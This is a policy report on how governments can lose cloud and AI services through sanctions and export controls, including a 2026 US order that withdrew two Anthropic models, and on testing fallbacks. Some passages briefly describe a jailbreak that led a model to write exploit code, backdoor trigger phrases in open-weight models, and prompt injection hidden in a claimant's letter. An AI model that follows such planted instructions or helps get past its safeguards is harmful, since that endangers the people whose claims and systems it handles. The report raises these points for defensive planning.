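Suppose Provider A sells to private customers in a small country whose government, but not its people, is under US sanctions. All the figures are invented except the legal maximum. Provider A makes $240,000 a year there and would have to spend $150,000 checking that no customer belongs to the government. Its lawyers expect some mistakes and see a 10 per cent chance each year that OFAC will find ten violations. In 2019 the civil maximum was a little over $300,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher. Ten violations could therefore cost about $3 million, so the expected penalty is about $300,000 a year.

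Provider A would lose $210,000 a year by staying, while blocking every connection from the country would cost it almost nothing. If its profit there were ten times as large and the other figures stayed the same, it would earn nearly $2 million by staying. This may partly explain why several suppliers left Russia slowly despite public pressure to leave faster.

Fines are usually much smaller than the maximum. In 2023 Microsoft paid OFAC just under $3 million to settle 1,339 apparent violations, or about $2,200 each. At that rate Provider A's expected penalty would be $2,200 a year, and staying would earn it almost $88,000. Its choice depends on whether its lawyers plan for the typical fine or the worst one. They have reasons to plan for the worst one, because a company can be liable for a violation it did not intend, and Microsoft's fine was low partly because it had reported itself.

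Companies leave the harm to customers out of this calculation because they seldom face consequences for closing an account by mistake. EFF, a digital rights group, collected several such cases during a period of tension between the United States and Iran. GoFundMe, a fundraising site, suspended two Canadian campaigns for a memorial to people killed aboard a Ukrainian airliner, and GitHub closed the account of a computer science professor at a Canadian university. EFF thought the law was complicated and open to broad readings, and a cautious company is most likely to restrict more than it has to under such a law.

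A government customer can make the supplier account for the harm of a wrongful suspension by writing a penalty for it into the contract. In the example, any penalty above $210,000 a year would make staying cheaper for the supplier. The clause must also specify who decides whether a sanction applied, because suppliers commonly reserve the right to stop service when they believe the law requires it.

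### A prosecutor's email and a refinery's accounts

Customers outside sanctioned countries can also lose service. In February 2025 the US administration sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

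Microsoft disputed that it had cut off the court, saying it had never stopped or suspended its services to the institution and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both sides agree that Khan lost his email, but Microsoft's wording does not make clear who closed the account. The loss of that one account led the court to decide later that year to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

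Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, lost much more at once. The EU sanctioned Nayara, which is about 49 per cent owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. Four days later its staff lost their Microsoft email and Teams accounts. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, saying that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data without notice, although it had paid for its licences in full and neither Indian nor American law required the cutoff. Microsoft restored the accounts on 30 July and said it was talking with the EU about continuing the service.

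Nayara's complaint about whose law applied is only partly convincing, because Microsoft has a large subsidiary in Ireland that must obey EU sanctions. But Microsoft restored the service while the sanctions were still in force, so either it had first read them too broadly or it found a lawful way to continue within eight days. In both cases, the practical lesson for a foreign ministry is that orders from governments other than a company's own can interrupt its service.

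### The sanctions cases side by side

The table uses the facts recorded for the Russian cutoffs and leaves out Amazon and Google, which kept serving existing customers there.

| Case | Trigger | Notice | What customers lost | Beyond the rules? | What kept working | Workaround | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack, 2018 | Update to enforce US embargoes | None | Accounts linked to embargoed countries | Yes, by mistake | Other accounts | None known | Mostly within 2 days |
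| GitHub, Iran, 2019 | US embargo | None | Private code, paid accounts | Company denied it | Public code | Publishing private code | After 17 months |
| Adobe, Venezuela, 2019 | Company's reading of a US order | 3 weeks | All accounts except Behance and enterprise, as planned | Probably | Behance, enterprise licences | Downloading files | At about the deadline |
| Oracle, Russia, 2022 | Company's decision | None | All services | Yes | Installed databases | Company forbade them | None |
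| SAP, Russia, 2022 | Company's decision | About 20 months for support | Cloud and support | Yes | Installed software | Moving data abroad | None |
| Microsoft, Russia, 2024 | EU ban | 2 weeks stated, 10 in practice | Cloud subscriptions | Possibly | Products not yet disconnected | Foreign accounts | None |
| Criminal Court, 2025 | US sanctions on one official | Unclear | One email account | Disputed | The court's other accounts | Swiss email | None known |
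| Nayara, 2025 | EU sanctions on the company | None, it says | Email, Teams, data | Disputed | Unclear | Indian email service | After 8 days |

The table omits replacement time because no customer published it. The closest evidence is that Nayara moved to an Indian email service within about a week, but email is among the easiest services to replace.

Eight cases are too few to support an average, and they are not a random sample. We know about them because users complained in public, a company issued a statement or somebody went to court. The sample leaves out customers who lost a service quietly and the many who kept theirs under similar sanctions, so it cannot show how likely a cutoff is. Half of the cases involve Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which may reflect how many customers Microsoft has more than how it treats them. Companies also tend to announce when they restore a service,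 which probably makes reversals look more common than they are.

Only the Russian cases and the court's are known to have involved public bodies. No government in the eight cases lost an AI model it was already using.

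## Learning from the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic supplied it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the US government barred foreigners from both, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski say those who lost access included government users in allied countries. So, unlike the sanctions cases, this cutoff took an AI model away from public bodies already using it.

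### Nineteen days

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars all foreign nationals from them, and Anthropic disables them for all customers |
| 15 June | Talks in Washington end without a change |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
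| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

The dispute began with researchers at Amazon, which also resells Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tried the same demonstration on other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce it, though the company had an obvious interest in that result. US officials took the Amazon report seriously, and one told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

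According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, which was 10:21 p.m. in London. Key writes in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that the company reportedly had 90 minutes to respond. Earlier calls with officials had given Anthropic some warning, but its customers had none, and offices that close at weekends would have found out on Monday.

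Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban extended to foreign employees of American companies and to cyber defenders working for international partners. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for Americans too.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reversed the order in two steps. His letter of 26 June exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later he lifted the remaining restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with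 the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity.

### An order that customers could not see coming

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The department also threatened criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, so the company had little reason to leave the models on while it worked out which customers it could still serve.

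Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep exports away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick used that regulation to require a licence for every foreign person, including people in Canada.

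Lawyers also dispute whether using a model over the internet is an export. The department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not. A bill now in Congress would let the department regulate such access, which suggests the bill's sponsors think it currently lacks that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone who sends Fable a question receives only the answer, not the model's parameters or code. The government could reply that a user who collects enough answers can train a rival model on them (distillation). The essay finds this reply weak because the export rules already exempt a similar case. Giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though the recipient could laboriously work out the source code from it.

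Legion, a legal software start-up, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to the models, according to SC Magazine UK. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never decide the case.

For a foreign ministry, the secrecy of the June 2026 order matters as much as its legality. Russian companies could read the EU's software ban in December 2023, 93 days before it applied to their existing contracts. Customers' lawyers could not have read the June order in advance, because the department wrote privately to one company.

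### What stopped and what kept running

Buying through a reseller gave no protection. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, on the day of the order. Customers of the large cloud platforms lost it at the same time because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain. These customers may also have waited longer to get it back. On 30 June Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return to its own services the next day, but promised to restore it on Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds only "as quickly as possible".

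Anthropic's older models stayed available everywhere, including Opus 4.8, which had been its best general model until three days before the order. A ministry that had not yet moved to Fable 5 would have been unaffected. Staying one release behind protected customers because the order targeted the newest model's capabilities, but it would not protect them from an order against the provider itself, like the one that removed Claude from US agencies in February.

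Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. An office that depended on Fable 5 for software work would have had to rerun its tests before treating the service as restored.

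The cutoff can be recorded with the same eight facts as the sanctions cases:

| Fact | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | US order after a report of a way past its safeguards | Same order |
| Notice period | None for customers, reportedly 90 minutes for Anthropic | Same |
| Scope | All foreign nationals, anywhere | Same |
| Overcompliance | Americans lost it too, because Anthropic could not check nationality | Same |
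| What kept working | All older Claude models | Same |
| Workarounds | None known | None known |
| Replacement time | Not published | Not published |
| Reversal | After 19 days, possibly later on cloud platforms | After 14 days for approved US organisations |

Overcompliance is the least certain entry. Anthropic withdrew more than the order required, but it could hardly have complied in 90 minutes any other way. Key cites Shakeel Hashim, editor of the newsletter Transformer, who argues that officials knew the order would take the models off the market for everyone. If he is right, the government chose the wider cutoff and Anthropic only carried it out.

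The benefits agency, whose figures are all invented, runs its letters service on Provider A's March release, so an order against Provider A's newest model would not have affected it. If the order had also covered the March release, on the same dates, the agency would have lost its model for 12 working days. In that time 240,000 letters would have arrived, and payments would have started to run late after the third day. Replacing the model takes 77 days even with a second provider already approved, so Provider A's model would have returned long before the substitute was ready. The agency could not have known that on the first evening. If it had started the replacement at once, it would have paid for unnecessary work, but waiting would have delayed the replacement by 19 days if the cutoff had proved permanent.

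### New models that arrive late

On the day Lutnick allowed the partial return of Mythos 5, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the US government's request. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026) reports that the group consisted of roughly twenty organisations, whose names OpenAI had shared with the government. The Commerce Department cleared the models for wider release on 8 July, after more testing, and they became available to the public the next day.

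This was a 13-day delay, and nobody lost a model already in use. It still weakens the case for a second American provider as a backup. For the last days of June, the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI were available only to organisations on lists that the US government had seen or approved. A ministry that had lost Fable 5 could have moved to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but not to its successor.

More delays of this kind are likely. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain new models before trusted partners receive them. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a classified threshold determines which models the scheme covers, so a foreign buyer can't tell in advance which releases will be delayed. OpenAI has said that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

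### What allied governments did

Prime Minister Keir Starmer's office lobbied Washington for an exemption over the weekend after the order, but Britain did not get one. A source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment. Both Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, and The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* rely on the Telegraph's report, so the wording of the reply comes from a single unnamed source. Koopman adds that US officials expected any relaxation to apply to the whole world rather than to particular allies, as it later did for Fable 5.

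France tried to negotiate on behalf of a group. President Emmanuel Macron, who was hosting the G7 summit in Evian, met leaders and technology executives on 17 June to discuss access to the most advanced models through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). But according to a later RUSI account, the participants did not discuss the directive itself and the meeting was inconclusive.

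On 18 June, members of the US House of Representatives wrote to the Commerce Department to ask about its legal authority (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, the British House of Commons science committee concluded that the government had no coherent framework for technological sovereignty and that the country risked being "cut off at the whim of its partners". The committee cited the restrictions on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

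In the same week, Britain's Government Digital Service asked cloud companies for two full-featured regions under UK jurisdiction and for systems that keep working when global connections are poor. These would help with other kinds of failure, but neither would have kept Fable 5 available. A group of companies that includes the arms maker BAE Systems has announced a British frontier model, which would address the problem directly if it proved good enough.

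### Measuring the harm

There seems to be no published measurement of the harm the withdrawal did to any public body. Key judged the disruption minimal, since Fable 5 had been available for only a few days and few people had access to Mythos 5. The evidence of harm consists of individual accounts. Legion's Canadian developers lost their tools, and Axios reported that allies' cyber capabilities suffered.

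The most detailed account is by a software developer who writes as theahura (2026) in *Tech Things*. The developer's coding agent stopped mid-task with a message that the model did not exist. The developer suspected a login problem or a usage limit, tried the API without success, and then started looking for a fault in the team's own software, until a friend explained that the government had banned the model. One anecdote isn't enough to estimate the cost of the withdrawal, but a ministry could avoid a similar delay in finding the cause by arranging for its provider to tell a named person as soon as a model is withdrawn.

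Researchers have measured an earlier and smaller cutoff. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), used this ban as a natural experiment. They collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries, and compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere on the same days. For example, if Italians' output fell by five units and everyone else's by two, this method would attribute a fall of three units to the ban. Italian developers' output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two business days and then recovered. Interest in tools for getting round internet blocks rose, so developers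 probably spent part of the lost time finding a way back to ChatGPT.

The two economists found a different effect when they repeated the work with more data. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) covers more than 36,000 users and measures output daily. In this version, less experienced Italian developers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. Beginners may have been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. Because the results changed between versions, the 50 per cent figure is a poor basis for any government's estimate.

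In a third study, Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in Italian companies more exposed to generative AI returned about 9 per cent less during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. This figure measures what investors expected, which may have been far from how much work the companies actually lost.

None of the three studies covers public offices. ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time of the cutoff, so few organisations can have built it into their workflows, and a cutoff of the same length today could do much more damage. But governments could copy the method. In June 2026 a department using Fable 5 lost its model while one using Opus 4.8 did not. An audit office could compare how many cases each closed per day before, during and after the withdrawal, if both kept daily records.

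### Shutting out one country

AI companies had closed their services to customers from particular countries before June 2026. OpenAI did not officially serve China, but Chinese developers used its API anyway. In June 2024 it gave them about two weeks' notice that it would block traffic from unsupported regions from 9 July. Microsoft, which sold the same models through its own cloud, said that its service for Chinese customers had not changed, and Chinese AI companies offered free use to developers who switched to their models. A reseller therefore kept some customers connected in 2024, but in 2026 resellers had to stop along with Anthropic because the restriction applied to the models themselves.

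In September 2025, Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever that organisation operates. Its terms already excluded China, but companies there could still get access through subsidiaries in other countries. Under the new rule, a Singapore firm with a Chinese parent lost its right to use Claude.

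Both companies acted on their own terms of service and sorted customers by where they connected from or who owned the firm. A provider can check these far more easily than a person's nationality, so neither company needed to ask for passports.

### Could Washington close a model to foreigners alone?

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found it implausible that an American model would be closed only to foreigners, since Anthropic could not carry out the order as written. If he is right, foreign governments have some protection, because any ban on foreigners would also affect American users, who can sue and complain to Congress. The Fable 5 case fits this view well, since Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, a customer sued within 11 days, and the model came back for all countries at once.

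Mythos 5 fits it less well. Approved American organisations could use the model again from 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for international partners. The government had avoided having to check nationality by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees. Most American organisations were also left off the list, so access depended on approval rather than citizenship, but allied cyber defenders were still excluded. A list like this is workable for a model with few customers, but nobody could quickly draw one up for hundreds of millions.

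The obstacle would also be smaller for an order written differently. The June order restricted access by nationality, which Anthropic could not check. If an order named countries instead, providers could enforce it with the location blocks they already apply to China, and Americans at home would keep their access. SC Magazine UK reports that Fable 5 returned with a system for verifying nationality. Anthropic does not mention such a system in its own account and attributes the return to the new classifier and its commitments to the government, so the report may be mistaken. If a provider did build a system for verifying nationality, it could carry out an order like June's as written.

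Woodward and Rogoyski draw the opposite lesson from the same events, which they say showed that access to frontier AI can be revoked. This is plainly true of the two newest models, and the partial return in June strengthens their case, since a government that can restore access selectively can ask for something in exchange. They note that the United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with Washington. In June Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", and when he lifted the controls he warned that the Commerce Department could reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. A foreign ministry that uses Fable 5 therefore depends on promises between Anthropic and the department, and can neither enforce them nor see whether Anthropic is keeping them.

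The June events support Woodward and Rogoyski's argument less strongly for the older models that most public services use, because the order did not cover those models. They also acknowledge that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which makes long withdrawals unattractive, although in June the government's order overrode that interest.

Martin addresses how likely a foreigners-only cutoff is, while they address whether one is possible, so both can be right. A planner could reasonably treat a cutoff of a widely used model as unlikely and probably short, because it would hurt Americans, and treat the loss of a restricted model such as Mythos 5 as more likely and harder to reverse. An order that named countries would be an exception, because it could stop the benefits agency's letters in a single evening while giving few American users a reason to object.

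## Testing the fallback before it is needed

If an order stopped Provider A's model this evening, the benefits agency's clerks would have to sort and answer letters by hand in the morning. The agency's inventory entry lists this as the fallback and marks it as untested. A test would show how many letters the clerks can handle and how much another model could help. The agency is invented.

### What each fallback survives

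The agency can choose between five kinds of fallback. Whether one still works depends on who ended the service:

| Fallback | Only Provider A stops | A US order stops every American provider | The cloud company closes the agency's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider B, also American | Works | Fails | Works if the agency buys it elsewhere |
| A provider in another country | Works | Works unless it runs on an American cloud | Works if the agency buys it elsewhere |
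| An open-weight model on the government's own machines | Works | Works | Works |
| The agency's older software | Works | Works | Works if it runs elsewhere |
| Clerks working by hand | Works | Works | Works if they can still open the files |

Provider B covers the more ordinary events, such as a dispute with Provider A, and its security approval costs only €12,000. A provider in another country answers to a different government, but few such providers come near the frontier. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) describes the French company Mistral as the nearest thing to a frontier-class open-weight developer outside the United States and China.

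The agency's older software sorts letters by keyword and fills in standard replies. It would still work in most cutoffs, but somebody has to keep its benefit rates up to date. The agency's ability to do the work by hand also declines, because clerks hired since it adopted the model may never have written a reply from scratch.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

An open-weight model on the government's own machines keeps working through all three cutoffs, so its quality matters a great deal. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

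On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had reached 337 on 1 September, so the lag was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Ergo had come out two days earlier but scored no higher than Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew in June.

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on 4 November. The gap also varies by task. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that the model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of command-line work, but ranked 13th, behind twelve closed models, on a leaderboard drawn from 17,500 real working sessions.

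The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months on 16 October 2026, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. In May, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of four months in general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compared two earlier Chinese models with closed ones and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests and models, so their figures can't be combined into a trend.

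The most detailed comparison is UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the British institute wrote with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It covers Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Score for exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine | 32% | 76% on average |
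| Flaws that let the model run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

The 76 per cent average comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do, so the gap between the products as sold is probably smaller. The simulated network also had no defenders. Even so, a national cyber agency that lost Mythos 5 in June would have had trouble finding an open-weight substitute.

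The benefits agency is in a better position because it still uses Provider A's March release. If that release was near the frontier in March, both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo have since passed it in general ability. Neither model has the agency's fine-tuning, which would take money and months to reproduce, but either can start as a fallback without it if clerks check every draft.

### The machines it takes

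Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, which is software for running models, the model divides much of its work among 896 groups of parameters, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for each token. This saves a lot of computing, but the memory of the graphics chips (GPUs) must still hold all 896.

Kimi K3's released file takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to AMD (2026), which ran the model on eight of its own MI355X chips. That is close to the minimum, and Northflank, a hosting company, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more for regular use. Hyperstack, which rents out chips, ran the model on 32 of Nvidia's older H100s at $64 an hour. In that single run, on hardware that was already available, the model was answering eleven minutes after the software started.

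Running such a cluster around the clock would cost about $560,000 a year, while renting it for a ten-day drill would cost about $15,000. Renting only after a cutoff would cost less than running it all year, but the capacity may be gone by then. A hosted fallback can also be full when an office needs it. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity (Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*).

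Answering benefits letters probably takes a much less capable model than Kimi K3. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips trail the frontier by a year or less. The benefits agency chooses a smaller open-weight model of this kind and installs it on machines the government already owns.

### Risks of the model's origin

A government can run a downloaded Chinese model on a network with no outside connection, so it does not have to send any data to China. Some risk remains, because developers can train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears, and testers who do not know the phrase may never trigger the hidden behaviour.

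Agent hijacking is a more practical concern for the benefits agency. A claimant could hide an instruction in a letter, such as "change the bank account on this claim", and a weakly protected agent might try to carry it out. CAISI found mixed security results for GLM-5.2, the model that GLM-5.3 replaced, although GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other Chinese models CAISI had tested. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot warns Kimi K3 users that the model may make unexpected decisions when a task is ambiguous. The agency can limit the damage by letting its fallback write drafts without giving it tools to change a claim.

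Woodward and Rogoyski think open-weight models are a more capable fallback than people commonly assume, but also a politically riskier one. Ministers may refuse to let a Chinese model answer claimants, or an ally may object. An agency has to settle whether it can use a Chinese model before a cutoff. If it can't, Ergo avoids the problem but adds another three months of lag.

The future supply of open-weight models is less certain. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it did not want its open releases to advance the frontier of cyber capability, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). In October, China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. Meta has judged one of its newest models unsuitable for open release, and Chavez sees signs that Alibaba is moving the same way. Of 23 government-backed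 projects outside the United States and China that built on an existing open-weight model, most used American models, most often Meta's Llama.

### Products sold as sovereign AI

Many companies offer governments "sovereign AI", a label that suggests freedom from foreign control. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford review, divide what the large American cloud companies sell into three tiers. The last column below applies their findings to a cutoff:

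| Type of cloud | Who runs it | Example | What a US order could still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud with extra controls | The American company | Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud | The whole service |
| Partner-run cloud | A local company using American technology | S3NS in France, built on Google Cloud | Updates, and closed American models |
| Disconnected cloud | Local staff with security clearance | Google Distributed Cloud | Updates and new models |

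In the first tier, customers can hold their own encryption keys, which keeps their files private but doesn't keep the service running. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services. Those promises have some value, but Anthropic had only 90 minutes to respond in June, and a court case takes much longer.

The second tier offers more protection because a local company holds the administrative controls. Amazon's European version is weaker on this point because, although staff living in the EU run it, Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries. Disconnected clouds offer the most protection of the three, but Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how isolated some of them are.

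Other products move the dependence elsewhere. OpenAI helps governments run its models in local data centres and adapt them to local languages, but the governments cannot inspect or modify the underlying system. Nvidia sells complete AI data centres, some ready in as little as 90 days. Buyers rely on Nvidia's chips and software, and US export controls have already delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

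Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products often change the form of dependence without ending it. Their institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the researchers advises Google. The conclusion is credible because it hardly suits these funders. The researchers' advice that governments accept some reliance on American companies suits them better, so it deserves more scrutiny.

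### What banks have to test

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and similar firms to prepare for losing a technology supplier. They must keep a register of their technology contracts, much like the inventory described earlier, and prepare an exit plan for every service that supports a critical or important function. A firm must be able to leave its supplier without disrupting its business, breaking its legal duties or harming customers.

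The Act also requires firms to test their exit plans "sufficiently" and review them periodically. They must test their continuity plans at least once a year, including a switch from the main systems to the backup. "Sufficiently" is open to interpretation. Talking through an exit plan in a meeting tests it in some sense, but won't reveal practical problems such as an expired password.

British bank supervisors distinguish a planned exit from a "stressed exit", which follows a supplier's failure and is close to a cutoff. They also require each bank to set the longest disruption it could tolerate to each important service, then test whether it can stay within that limit under severe but plausible conditions. The benefits agency already has such a limit, because payments start to run late after three days.

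Known government drills test the loss of things like offices or the global internet, and no government seems to have published the results of a drill that took away an AI model. US federal departments have for years practised doing essential work from alternative sites in an exercise called Eagle Horizon. In December 2019, Russia's communications ministry announced that it had tested running the national internet without the outside world, and that users had noticed nothing. It released few details, so outsiders could not check the result.

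### A drill, step by step

1. Choose a service from the inventory whose loss would soon cause harm. Before the drill, write down what counts as an acceptable result and when to stop for safety.
2. Tell only the drill's director and one technician the date. At the chosen hour, the technician blocks all traffic to the provider and disables the service's access keys. The block also has to cover search, monitoring and coding tools that use the same provider.
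3. Record the hours until the fallback produces its first usable work.
4. Each day, record the share of tasks that staff finish acceptably and the number still waiting. Experienced staff then recheck a random sample for errors without knowing which method produced each one.
5. Restore the main model, repair whatever caused delays, and repeat the drill a few months later with a different kind of cutoff.

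Some services can't be safely interrupted for a test. If the ambulance service removed its call notes during live emergencies, someone could die. Its staff could test the fallback on recordings of old calls instead, but without much of the pressure of a live call.

### The benefits agency's two drills

The agency cuts off 30 of its 300 clerks from the AI provider for ten working days and gives them a random tenth of the letters, 2,000 a day. Any letter still waiting after two days goes to clerks outside the drill so that nobody is paid late, but the agency counts it as unanswered. The other 270 clerks provide a comparison because they answer the same kinds of letter on the same days.

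Working by hand, the drill clerks answer 25 per cent of their letters. For the whole agency that would be 5,000 letters a day, or about 17 per clerk, at 27 minutes each. The fallback raises the share to 80 per cent, but it takes five days to start:

| Day | What delayed the fallback (invented) | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff thought they had a login problem | Provider A alerts a named person when a model stops |
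| 2 | Nobody knew who could authorise another model | One official and a deputy have that power |
| 3 | The model's instructions were in Provider A's tools | The agency keeps its own copy |
| 4 | Another department was using the machines | A written agreement gives urgent services priority |
| 5 | Clerks had no accounts on the fallback | The agency creates them in advance |

The repairs take eight staff-days and cost €3,200. Four months later the agency repeats the drill on an unannounced date:

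| Measure (all figures invented) | Unprepared | Rehearsed |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback starts | Day 6 | Day 1, after two hours |
| Letters answered by clerks alone | 25% | 25% |
| Letters answered with the fallback | 80% | 80% |
| Errors in 200 rechecked replies written with the fallback | 8 | 7 |

The rehearsal improved the starting time but not the model. The fall from eight errors to seven is not evidence of a better model, because with eight errors in a sample of 200, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8 per cent. The agency would need to recheck several thousand replies to detect a small improvement.

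Day 6 is well past the agency's limit. In the rehearsed drill, the fallback starts in time but leaves one letter in five unanswered, so clerks have to prioritize letters that affect payments. The starting time also depends on the government having already approved the open-weight model and bought the machines. Without the approval, the fallback would have started about 90 days later.

An agency that answers 80 per cent of its letters with the fallback still needs at least 77 days to replace Provider A with Provider B, but the fallback keeps most of the service running in the meantime.

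### When a drill looks better than a real cutoff

Departments have reason to choose an easy drill, since a bad result embarrasses the managers who report it. The invented government could cut off its office assistant for a week, find that everyone coped, and declare itself ready, having learned almost nothing about the letters or the ambulance calls. If an audit office picks the service to test from the inventory, departments can't choose an easy one.

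Advance warning makes a drill's results look better than those of a sudden cutoff. Clerks who know the date will clear their backlog and save the model's instructions the night before, and technicians will check the accounts. Such preparation would have prevented half of the delays in the agency's first drill, and no one would have discovered the problems behind them. Most of the customers who lost Fable 5 in June had no warning, so a drill for that kind of cutoff should give none.

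If the model reads 20 pages of the claimant's file with each letter, the full service sends it more than 7,000 tokens a second during working hours. The agency's own drill sent a tenth of that, so the machines could pass the drill and still fail under the real load. The agency can check this by sending the machines a full day's old letters at the normal rate. It should also repeat the manual part of the drill every year, since the 25 per cent will probably fall as experienced clerks leave.

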